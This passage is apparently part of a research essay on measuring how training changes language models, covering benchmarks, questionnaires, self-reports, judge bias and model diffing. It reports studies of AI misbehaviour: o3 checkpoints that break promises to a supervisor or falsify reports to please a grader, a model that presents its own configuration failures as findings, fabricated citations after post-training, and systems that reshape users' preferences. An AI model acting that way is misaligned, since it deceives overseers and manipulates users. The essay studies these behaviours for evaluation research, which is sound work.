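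Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when every model was trained for each test. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, instead of 76%.

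Zhang and colleagues say that the method measures a model's potential, which is useful for choosing a checkpoint to develop further, and that it does not replace testing a model as released. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the earlier and later checkpoints and B is the extra training, the method estimates

E[y(B(θ₁))] − E[y(B(θ₀))]

instead of E[y(θ₁)] − E[y(θ₀)]. Both quantities are legitimate, but a customer who uses the later checkpoint without further training experiences only the second.

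The extra training can remove differences between checkpoints, but it can also reveal differences that an ordinary test misses. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B. On some tasks the untuned checkpoints never improved, but fine-tuning revealed that further pretraining had improved the model. However, models fine-tuned on classification tasks scored 61% lower on average on tasks that required writing text. A test after extra training is therefore informative about the skill that the training targeted, but may misrepresent the checkpoint's other abilities.

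The result also depends on what the extra training contains. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, first on a single example with a known answer and then on the test questions, where the model is rewarded for giving its most common answer. Changing the single example altered the score by less than one point.

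This method almost closed an average gap of 27 points between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions fine-tuned for reasoning. Wang and Heckel conclude that the base model already had largely similar reasoning ability, which is the "revealed" explanation from Paul and Healy's argument applied to a skill. The small amount of supervision makes this explanation plausible, but the final scores alone cannot rule out that the extra training taught the base model something the fine-tuned models had already learned. One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, which suggests that its training had added more than familiarity with the task.

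The evaluator also has to choose how much extra training to give. *No Second Run* (2026) gave pretraining checkpoints from different stages different amounts of fine-tuning, because the early ones were worse at following instructions. It also found that scores tend to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data, at a rate that differs between models. Suppose that after 1,000 examples one model scores 50 and gains 4 points for every tenfold increase in data, while another scores 44 and gains 8. After 10,000 examples the scores are 54 and 52, and after 100,000 they are 58 and 60. The ranking therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the evaluator gives, even when both models get the same amount.

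### When the extra training changes the values

Equal extra training is much less suitable for comparing values, because the result can depend more on the evaluator's training method than on the checkpoints. If an evaluator had given each of Liu and colleagues' eleven checkpoints a round of SFT on balanced opinions before testing, all eleven would have scored about 0.5, and the most Republican model would have looked the same as the most Democratic. DPO on the same data would have left most of the difference between them.

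It makes sense to ask how well each model could perform a skill after practice. With enough training, however, almost any model will express almost any opinion, so its opinion afterwards is poor evidence of what it favoured before. Restricting the extra training to neutral material helps only partly. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken refusals, and *Similar Models Learn Differently* indicates that such losses can differ between checkpoints that started out equal. Testing a checkpoint after extra training measures how well its values persist through that kind of fine-tuning, which matters to a company whose customers will fine-tune the model. It doesn't measure the values the checkpoint had before the extra training.

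A more promising use of extra training is to teach two copies of each checkpoint opposite lessons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers and users wanted, or what it believed the grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward. Both would usually produce the same behaviour.

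The researchers therefore wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

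| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Comparing each retrained copy with its original would have been confusing. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes any effect that is equal in both, as with the two adapters in *LeakScale*, so the researchers could compare the differences across stages, 78 against 16.

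That comparison still assumes that the checkpoints learn equally well from the documents, and a late checkpoint might learn better. Højmark and colleagues checked this with harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and with pairs of authorities that did not include the grader. They trained 36 models from each of the four checkpoints. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have changed those preferences too. The growth was clear on two of the four tests examined most closely, and results were mixed on the other two.

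The evidence comes from one training run, and comparing the copies does not remove every effect of the extra training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning produces a new model, while their conclusions are about the original. They have to assume that the documents changed only the targeted beliefs, and they did not test this by comparing the original and retrained checkpoints on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

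## Questionnaires and self-reports before and after training

Giving both checkpoints the same questionnaire seems a simple way to test whether training changed a model's preferences, but training may also change how the model interprets the questions or uses the rating scale. Psychologists have long found this problem when testing people before and after a course or a treatment, and a control group doesn't remove it.

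### Three kinds of change

In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in people's ratings. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) illustrates them with staff who rate their managers before and after a training programme. Alpha change is real change on a stable scale, as when the managers behave differently and the ratings reflect it. Beta change is recalibration of the scale, as when an employee gives 3 out of 5 to behaviour she would earlier have given 2. Gamma change is a changed understanding of the concept. If employees come to mean something else by "peer leadership", their later ratings measure something different, and subtracting the earlier ones makes little sense.

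Any of the three kinds of change could raise a rating from 2 to 3. To correct for beta change, Bedeian and colleagues ask respondents on each occasion to rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. The researcher then finds the line Y = a + bX that best predicts each person's later ideal ratings (Y) from the earlier ones (X). If a = 1 and b = 1, every ideal rating rose by a point. An earlier rating of 2 for actual conditions is therefore equivalent to a later 3, and someone who moved from 2 to 3 has reported no real change.

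This correction is unsuitable when training may have changed a model's values. If the later checkpoint favours more caution in every situation, its ideal ratings for caution will all rise, and the correction will subtract that rise as if only the model's use of the scale had changed. Bedeian and colleagues classify a changed ideal as gamma change, which the researcher has to rule out before applying the correction. But they check for gamma change mainly by looking for a weak correlation between the earlier and later ideals, and a uniform rise would not weaken that correlation.

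### Asking people about their earlier selves

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes the 1979 study by Howard and colleagues that introduced the term "response shift". After a programme designed to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, but said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that it had changed the standards by which participants judged themselves. Health researchers now use the term when patients change their standards, the importance they give to different parts of life, or their idea of what quality of life is.

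Howard and colleagues proposed the then-test to correct for response shift, a change in the standards people use to rate themselves. After the programme, people answer the same questions twice, once about themselves as they are now and once about themselves as they were before it started. Both ratings should follow the same standards, so the difference between them should show the real change. The difference between the retrospective rating and the original pre-test rating should show the response shift.

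The then-test performed badly when researchers tried it on 314 people taking courses in managing chronic illness. Participants completed the Health Education Impact Questionnaire before and after the course, and also completed a then-test, in which they rated in retrospect how they had been before it. To compare the pre-test fairly with the post-test, researchers had to remove four questions that had not worked in the same way both times. They had to remove twelve to compare the then-test with the post-test, even though participants were supposed to apply the same standard to both. Poor recall, a wish to give a good impression and beliefs about how much a course ought to help may all have contributed.

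Including the then-test can change answers to the other questions. *The inclusion of 'then-test' questions in post-test questionnaires alters post-test responses* (2012) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 949 course participants to three versions of the final questionnaire. Those whose version included then-test questions rated their present state higher on six of the eight scales.

Interviews suggest why the then-test, in which people rate their earlier state retrospectively, fails. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy. Patients changed their standard of comparison 83 times between the post-test and the then-test, but only 70 times between the pre-test and the post-test. One woman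 rated her present quality of life at 3 by comparing it with life before cancer, then rated her earlier quality of life at 7 by comparing it with the present. Only 60 of 162 retrospective answers matched the pre-test in both the period and the condition the patient described. The then-test distorts results less in some settings. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, a study of medical students, replacing the real pre-test with a then-test changed the estimated gain in performance by only 3.3%.

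A then-test is of little use to a developer, because a trained checkpoint has no memory of answering as its predecessor, and the developer can still give the questionnaire to a frozen copy of that predecessor. Response shift remains a problem, however, because the two checkpoints may apply different standards. A developer can look for it by giving both checkpoints the same written account of someone's conduct and asking them to rate how cautious it is. If the frozen copy rates it 2 and its successor rates it 3, the successor is either using the scale differently or interpreting "cautious" differently, because both rated the same conduct.

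### When two scores are comparable

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the condition that a test measures the same concept in the same way in different groups or at different times. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the usual model of an answer y to one question:

y = ν + λη + ε.

Here η is the underlying trait, such as warmth. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, the intercept ν is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is random error.

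Invariance comes in levels. At the lowest, the same questions group together in both populations. The next level, metric invariance, adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. If the loadings are equal, the average answers of trained models (1) and base models (0) differ by

ȳ₁ − ȳ₀ = (ν₁ − ν₀) + λ(η̄₁ − η̄₀).

Only the last term concerns the trait. With λ = 1, a rise of 0.20 might come entirely from greater warmth, or half of it might come from a general shift towards higher numbers.

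Tests of invariance can catch serious failures. In one experiment in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works*, some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. The tests showed that the two sets of answers did not measure the same thing. However, the tests analyse how answers vary across many respondents, so a developer cannot apply them to just one frozen copy and one successor.

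### Sixty-seven models before and after post-training

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) had enough models to run such tests. They built a questionnaire of 48 statements about the respondent's inner life. Half measure dimension A, the willingness to claim distress, loss of control, flaws or risky ambitions, as in "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". The other half measure dimension B, the willingness to claim warmth, absorption and meaning, as in "Even little things can make me happy". Models rated each statement in a separate session, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

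The study covered 206 open models from 11 organisations and compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions. B was higher after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average, and the average rose at every organisation. A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, A fell from 0.47 to 0.08. The trained model no longer endorsed statements of distress and weakness about itself, but it could still endorse them and did so far more often when asked to answer as a typical person.

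Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that post-training "installs" a warm self-description, and they stress that the scores are not evidence of experience. The scores also cannot show whether training created a preference or revealed one, and the testimony of Paul and Healy's students has the same limitation.

The answers also have a different structure in base and post-trained models. A and B were largely separate among post-trained models, but among the 82 base models, those that claimed more warmth also tended to claim more distress (a correlation of 0.52), and a single general factor accounted for both. A base model's B score therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to claim any inner experience, while an assistant's reflects a tendency to claim pleasant ones. If so, subtracting one score from the other is like comparing ratings of "peer leadership" made under two different definitions.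 The answers to the B statements certainly changed, but it is doubtful that they show an increase in a single trait that both models have.

Plisiecki and colleagues defend the comparison for B. A formal test rejected equal loadings between base and post-trained models, but the difference was mostly in A, where the average loading was 0.61 before post-training and 0.70 after. The averages for B were 0.65 and 0.64. The B loadings are reassuring, but comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts, which equal loadings do not guarantee.

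A general tendency to agree would shift the intercepts. B counts agreement as warmth on 20 of its 24 statements and disagreement on the other four. If post-training raised agreement with every statement by 0.15, B would rise by 0.15 × (20 − 4)/24 = 0.10 without any increase in warmth. The questionnaire includes opposites, such as feeling anxious and feeling relaxed, to detect models that agree with both. B tended to rise more in pairs where this tendency grew more (correlation 0.51), so the tendency may account for part of the 0.20.

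The entanglement may be partly an artefact, because the base models gave noisier answers and took the test in a different format. The dimensions were also not separate in every group of assistants. A and B correlated at 0.63 among the 32 models accessed through a hosted service, which Plisiecki and colleagues attribute to the group containing only large frontier releases.

### Differences in the test format

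Assistants normally receive a question inside a chat template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models are not trained to follow these templates. When Plisiecki and colleagues tried one on a base model, about 5% of its answers were usable. Presenting the question as plain text for the model to continue raised this to about 50%, and restricting the model to the numbers on the scale raised it to 100%. They used the last method for all the base models and chat formats for nearly all the assistants, so their paired differences combine the effects of post-training and format.

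The restriction also prevented base models from refusing. Assistants could refuse or answer in the wrong form, and 23 of them gave too few valid answers to receive a score, which removed 11 of the 78 available pairs. An average of numerical answers leaves out models that decline to describe their feelings, even though declining shows something about their training.

One remedy is to give both models identical raw text. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) did this in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* with seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The models used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to one questionnaire to predict their answers to several others. The researchers then measured how strongly the predictions linked different traits, on a scale where 1 matches the strength of the links in the students' own answers. Instruction tuning raised this figure by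 0.22 on average. Since both models in each pair received the same prompts, a difference in wording or template cannot explain the increase.

In a test on one tuned model with 50 of the students, changing the format by adding the official chat template still lowered the figure from 1.44 to 1.34, a drop nearly half as large as the average effect of instruction tuning. The drop could be larger or smaller in other models. The task was also about other people's answers, so the result does not show how much format affects a model's statements about itself.

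Identical prompts have a cost, because an assistant without its template is not in the condition in which people use it. A developer can separate the two effects by testing the assistant both ways. Let F be the base model's score on raw text, R the assistant's score on the same raw text, and C the assistant's score with its chat template. Then

C − F = (C − R) + (R − F).

Suppose an assistant scores 0.66 for warmth with its chat template and 0.58 on raw text, while the same model before post-training scores 0.46 on raw text. Of the total difference of 0.20, 0.08 comes from adding the template and 0.12 from post-training. Customers use the assistant with the template, but only the 0.12 difference compares the two sets of weights on the same input.

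Another remedy, which Hsu and colleagues also used, is to read the probability that a model gives to each permitted answer instead of having it write one. This produces a score for every question, but the score can be misleading when the model would have written something else. For example, a base model might give the five numbers on a scale a combined probability of 2%, and otherwise continue with more questionnaire items. Rescaling the 2% to 100% makes a faint tendency look like a considered answer. An assistant that would almost always refuse to answer also gets a score. Reporting the combined probability alongside the score would reveal both cases.

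A developer could also briefly train both checkpoints to answer with a number, using neutral material such as estimates of length or weight. This would let a base model answer in the required form without restricting its choices. Equal extra training works well for comparing skills, but it can change the preferences that a questionnaire is meant to measure. Repeating the exercise with different neutral material would give some idea of how large this effect is. Identical raw prompts are the safer starting point for comparing values, because they don't change the weights.

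### What recognisable questions measure

Even if the format problem were solved, questionnaire scores would not be a good guide to other behaviour. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suspected that models recognise what a standard question is about and give the answer that fits. They rewrote 84 statements from two established questionnaires, one on values and one on personality, to make their purpose less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking when everyone else has run out of things to say.

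Four base models and their instruction-tuned versions answered the original and rewritten statements. The study then calculated the share of variation in each model's answers that depended on which value a statement was about. After instruction tuning, this share rose from 42% to 61% on the original values questionnaire but hardly changed on the rewritten statements (45.3% to 44.7%). This suggests that tuning partly taught the models to respond to the obvious subject of a question, so the rise may not mean that their values became more definite. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, however, and the personality questionnaire showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

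Song and colleagues also measured models' values without asking about them. They used 104 real requests, many of them for advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked these replies to particular values using ratings from 681 people. Song and colleagues based each model's value profile on the probability it assigned to each reply. After instruction tuning, scores for socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaire, but in only 7 of 12 on the replies.

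Tuning changed the reply-based profiles in much the same way across the four pairs, but these changes differed from those on the questionnaire. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two patterns of change point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated, the four pairs' reply-based changes had an average similarity of 0.78 to one another. Within a pair, the average similarity between the reply-based and questionnaire changes was −0.10. A developer with only the questionnaire would have reported a shift towards kindness that the reply-based profiles do not support.

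The reply-based test also has limits. Researchers chose the replies in advance, so a model may assign one a fairly high probability and still never write it, and tuning can make a reply more probable because of its style instead of its values. Still, the two tests disagree, so researchers cannot treat a change in questionnaire scores as a change in conduct. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the reply-based test has some relation to what the questionnaires measure.

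### Training a model to report on itself

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes training models to give accurate self-reports instead of relying on untrained ones. A developer would train a model on questions about itself with known answers, such as how often it solves a certain kind of problem, and hope that the skill extends to questions without known answers, such as whether it has desires. Perez and Long are not confident that this would work.

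Even if training taught a model to report its internal states accurately, it might also create, destroy or alter those states. For example, according to some theories, consciousness consists in a system's representing its own internal states, so teaching a model to do this could make it conscious. The trained copy may therefore report accurately on states that the original never had. A frozen copy still has the original states, but it has not learned to report them.

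Perez and Long argue that reports about a trained model can sometimes still support a conclusion about the original model, but only in one direction. Suppose training could add a certain preference but not remove it. If the original model had the preference, the trained model must have it too. An accurate report that the trained model lacks the preference therefore shows that the original lacked it, but a report that the trained model has it doesn't show whether the original did.

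The reverse holds when training could only remove a preference. Perez and Long imagine a company that rewards its model both for being truthful and for denying that it has preferences. The model can do both only if it has no preferences, so this training pushes towards removing them. If the trained model still truthfully reports a preference, the original probably had it too.

The argument works only if the reports are accurate and we know which way training changes the trait. Post-training rewards warm self-descriptions, so an assistant's claim to be warm is weak evidence about its base model, and a reliable denial would be stronger evidence. The 62 rises in Plisiecki and colleagues' study are, like the claim of warmth, the less informative kind of result. For core preferences, the direction is often unknown, since training that strengthens a preference for caution may weaken one for candour.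 In that case, neither a claim nor a denial supports an inference about the earlier checkpoint.

Perez and Long also propose a matched control for self-report training. One copy of the model learns to answer questions about itself, such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The control copy learns from similar questions that need no self-knowledge, such as what the average accuracy on those questions is. Both copies then answer questions such as whether they feel pain. If the first copy is more likely to answer yes, Perez and Long would count the difference as evidence from introspection, because both copies practiced that style of question.

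They recommend repeating the training with small variations, such as presenting the examples in a different order. If two copies behave alike and are equally accurate on the questions with known answers, but disagree about whether they feel pain, neither report deserves much weight. The report from a single run may be an accident of that run, as with the admissions of failure that varied widely between training seeds.

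## Judging one checkpoint by another's values

Self-reports describe the two checkpoints, but developers often want to know whether the later model is better than the earlier one, or better off. Each checkpoint can rate both models' answers, but the ratings may conflict if training changed the model's preferences. Philosophers have studied the same conflict in people deciding whether to go through an experience that will change what they want.

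### Choosing for a changed self

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. L.A. Paul's problem of transformative choice is that some decisions, such as whether to have a child, do not fit this procedure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two reasons for this, which are that the person does not know what the experience will be like and that it will change how she values things. Not knowing the experience in advance is hardly a problem for a developer who already has both models' answers. The change in values is still a problem, because the earlier checkpoint's preferences may rank the outcomes differently from the later one's.

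One answer is to use the preferences the person has when she decides. This suits a case of Derek Parfit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. But the rule would also protect a young bigot's ideals from an education that would change them.

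Using the later preferences avoids this, but it justifies any change that leaves the subject content, including the vampire's bite. It also gives the person deciding little reason to go ahead. The philosopher Chan makes this point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to try to believe in God because infinite happiness awaits believers. If conversion would turn the unbeliever into someone else, that other person would receive the happiness.

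Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) weighs both. Each past, present and future self has its own value function, and the person maximises a weighted combination. With one earlier and one later self, the value of an outcome x is

V(x) = w · u_old(x) + (1 − w) · u_new(x),

where w is the weight on the earlier self's values. Paul has two objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The formula treats a person's future selves as third parties, when the problem was how to choose as one continuing person. It also adds values from two different scales, which makes sense only if a unit on one is worth a unit on the other. The first objection matters less for checkpoints, which really are two separate models. The second applies in full.

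The philosopher Briggs would count only the preferences a person actually has at some time, without favouring present ones over future ones. This rule excludes preferences the person would have had on a path they did not take. It gives no basis for choosing between the preferences of a frozen copy and those of its successor, because both sets exist.

Paul's answer is to choose for the sake of discovery. Someone who cannot compare the outcomes can still ask whether she wants to find out what the experience is like and who she would become. Wanting to find out can make her decision reasonable, but it does not show which outcome is better. Likewise, a developer's curiosity may justify a training run without showing that the resulting checkpoint is an improvement.

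### What each standard rewards

The choice of standard matters in practice when somebody optimises for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses AI systems that can change their users' preferences. Researchers usually model an AI system's decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the system is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t, moves to a new state and collects a reward given by a fixed function R. The aim is to maximise total reward over H steps.

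Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for whatever affects the user's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action may be good under one θ and bad under another, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the state. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under every θ that the user could reach.

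In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, which would make him believe them. Bob currently never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, the first showing earns −100 and each later one earns +100. The total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time use roughly this standard.

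Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table covers the five that matter most for comparing checkpoints.

| Preferences used to judge | What the standard favours |
|---|---|
| Those at the start | Entrenching the initial preferences, or pursuing them even if the person comes to hate the result |
| Those at the end | Any influence that leaves the person easy to satisfy |
| Those held at each step | Influence whose later rewards outweigh the initial objection |
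| Those the person would have had without the system | No improvement on how the preferences would have developed anyway |
| All reachable preferences, each compared with inaction | Only influence that none of them counts as harm, which may mean inaction |

A system judged by its user's initial preferences gains nothing by making the user easier to please. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one. The standard can even favour changing a person's preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. Judged by that ambition, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

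These results concern people, but similar incentives would arise if a developer used checkpoints' verdicts to choose between training recipes. A recipe could win by producing a model that approves of whatever it writes, if that later checkpoint were the judge. If the earlier checkpoint judged instead, a recipe that preserved that checkpoint's faults could beat one that corrected them.

The fourth standard in the table needs a control, since it depends on how preferences would have developed without the system. A frozen checkpoint's preferences do not develop, so for checkpoints this standard is the same as the first. A cautious rule based on the fifth standard is to accept the later model only if both checkpoints rate its answers at least as highly as the earlier model's. This rule is weaker than the standard Carroll and colleagues define, which also covers every other set of preferences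 that training could have produced. Even so, it may block every change if the two checkpoints have opposed values.

### Three raters and two sets of answers

A developer can see how much the verdict depends on the judge by having both checkpoints and a fixed outside judge score both checkpoints' answers. All three judges should get the same prompts, answers and scoring instructions, with the checkpoints' names removed and the order randomised. The averages below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

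| Rater (invented data) | Earlier model's answers | Later model's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Later checkpoint | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| Outside judge | 65 | 75 | +10 |

A developer who asked each checkpoint to rate only its own work would see a rise from 80 to 90. That rise of 10 combines a change in the answers with a change of rater, and it divides in two ways:

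90 − 80 = (60 − 80) + (90 − 60) = −20 + 30

90 − 80 = (90 − 50) + (50 − 80) = 40 − 30.

The first term in each line is the change in the answers. The earlier checkpoint judges that change in the first line, and the later checkpoint judges it in the second. The same rise therefore includes either a decline of 20 or an improvement of 40 in the answers, depending on which checkpoint judges them. The rise is no more informative than a questionnaire score affected by response shift.

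Pettigrew's formula gives the earlier answers 80w + 50(1 − w) and the later ones 60w + 90(1 − w), where w is the weight on the earlier checkpoint's ratings. The later answers win if w is below two-thirds. However, the later checkpoint's 40-point gap between the two sets of answers may reflect wider use of the scale instead of a stronger preference. Halving that gap to 20 lowers the threshold for w to one-half. To help align the scales, both checkpoints could rate the same correct and incorrect sums. If the later checkpoint rates them twice as far apart as the earlier one does, that is a reason to halve its other gaps, provided that both care equally about arithmetic errors.

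The table does not show that training changed the model's values. Suppose each checkpoint gives its own answers 30 extra points because they are phrased the way it would phrase them. Without this bonus, both checkpoints would give the earlier answers 50 and the later ones 60, the same 10-point difference the outside judge found. The scores therefore fit two models with identical values and a bias toward their own phrasing just as well as they fit two models with opposed values.

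To distinguish these cases, the developer can have both checkpoints rate answers that neither of them wrote, such as pairs of repairs by human programmers, one quick and one thorough. If the earlier checkpoint rates the thorough repairs higher and the later one rates the quick repairs higher, a bias towards their own answers cannot explain the difference.

The scores also don't show whether the later model is better off. They are ratings of answers, and a model can rate its own answers highly even if the training did nothing to satisfy its predecessor's preferences.

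### Models that favour their own work

A checkpoint acting as judge could plausibly score its own answers too highly, and a more capable later checkpoint is not necessarily a fairer judge. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce models' bias towards their own output and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

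A model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model that makes such an error while doing the work may well repeat it when grading.

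An outside judge avoids direct self-preference, but it should not be closely related to either checkpoint. If the developer trained the later checkpoint on the judge's answers, the judge may favour that checkpoint for resembling the judge. Researchers call this preference leakage. The earlier checkpoint gets no such advantage, so using the same judge for both does not make the comparison fair.

### Whether a fixed judge's biases cancel

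Kaplan argues that a judge need not be perfect, or more capable than the models it scores, to detect a change between two versions. If its biases are the same before and after, they cancel. Let q₀ and q₁ be the true quality of the earlier and later answers, and b₀ and b₁ the judge's average error on each. The measured change is

(q₁ + b₁) − (q₀ + b₀) = (q₁ − q₀) + (b₁ − b₀).

The last term vanishes if b₁ = b₀. For example, a judge that gives everyone 10 points too many still measures the difference correctly. Kaplan cites his null test as direct evidence that the errors cancel, since two samples from an unchanged model scored the same on average. But those samples contained the same kinds of answers, so the test does not show that the errors still cancel after training has changed the answers.

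Kaplan acknowledges that a judge cannot detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. A judge that cannot look up references will treat an invented citation as a real one, so it would miss the increase in fabrication that *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found after post-training. It might even score the later model higher for citing more sources.

A judge that misses only some harmful answers can still detect a rise in them, but will understate it. In a check on 200 medical questions, Kaplan's scorer labelled every correct answer safe but recognised only 77% of the known harmful answers. At those error rates, a true rise of 40 percentage points in harmful advice would appear as a rise of about 31. The errors do not cancel, even though the judge's rules and error rates are the same for both models, because the later model gives more harmful answers for the judge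 to miss.

A judge's style biases can fail to cancel when two checkpoints are compared, even if quality has not changed. Suppose a judge gives 5 extra points to any answer with headings and bullet points, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 90%. The average score rises by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, even though the content is no better. This could easily happen, because preference training often changes style.

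Kaplan's data include a possible case of a judge's errors changing with training. With reasoning off, Qwen trained on correct advice gave 5 percentage points more aligned self-interest answers than the unmodified model, according to the scorer that sorts answers into categories. The judge that grades from 1 to 7 scored the trained model 0.14 lower. The two scorers measure slightly different things, and both differences are small enough that chance may explain the conflict. But the first scorer was known to assign a category even to answers that misunderstood the question. When Kaplan set aside answers that took no position, the 5-point gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, so part of it may have come from a change in how often the model gave such answers.

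A developer can test whether b₁ = b₀ by having people grade a random sample of answers from each checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores estimates b₀ for one sample and b₁ for the other. This treats the human scores as the standard, so it misses any bias the graders share with the judge. The developer can also have an unrelated model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before the judge scores them. If the later checkpoint's advantage disappears, it probably came from style, unless the rewriting also removed content.

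### Choosing the standard

A written rubric applied by the same unbiased graders makes two checkpoints' scores comparable, but a different rubric may lead to a different conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard for Epoch's employees. A researcher tracking technical progress might care more about the benchmark index, while an employer might care more about whether the models meet the standard for employees.

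One of the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare uses an external standard, which they call "privileged reward". They object that pursuing it can still push a person away from the preferences it encodes, as in Derek's case, and that someone has to choose which reward function to privilege. They also show that mathematics alone may not be enough to make that choice, because a different story with the same structure and numbers as Bob's can make the system's influence seem desirable.

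The invented ratings have the same limitation, because they could come from training that made a flattering model candid or from training that did the reverse. Most people would trust the candid checkpoint, whether it came earlier or later, because they already think candour is better than flattery.

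## Looking inside the models for old and new preferences

Refusal counts, questionnaires and ratings all measure a model's output, which can change in the same way whether training revealed an existing preference or replaced it with a new one. An experimenter can also read every number the model computes while answering, change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes. Model diffing is the use of such methods to find out how two checkpoints differ.

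Most of the results suggest that training reuses what the earlier checkpoint already contained. This supports the "revealed" explanation less than it seems to, because a model can contain everything needed to form a preference without having that preference.

### What each explanation predicts

A language model divides text into tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. To find a direction for harmful requests, researchers average the activations over many such requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. They can then strengthen the concept by adding a multiple α of the direction d to the activations h while the model works,

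h′ = h + αd,

which they call steering. To remove the concept, they subtract the part of h that lies along d.

Suppose a model gives malicious advice after fine-tuning but did not before. Three internal tests seem relevant.

| Test | If training revealed malice | If training built it from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a matching direction in the earlier checkpoint | Present | Absent |
| Strengthen that direction in the earlier checkpoint | Malicious advice appears | No such direction to strengthen |
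| Put the earlier checkpoint's activations back into the later one | Malicious advice stops | Malicious advice stops |

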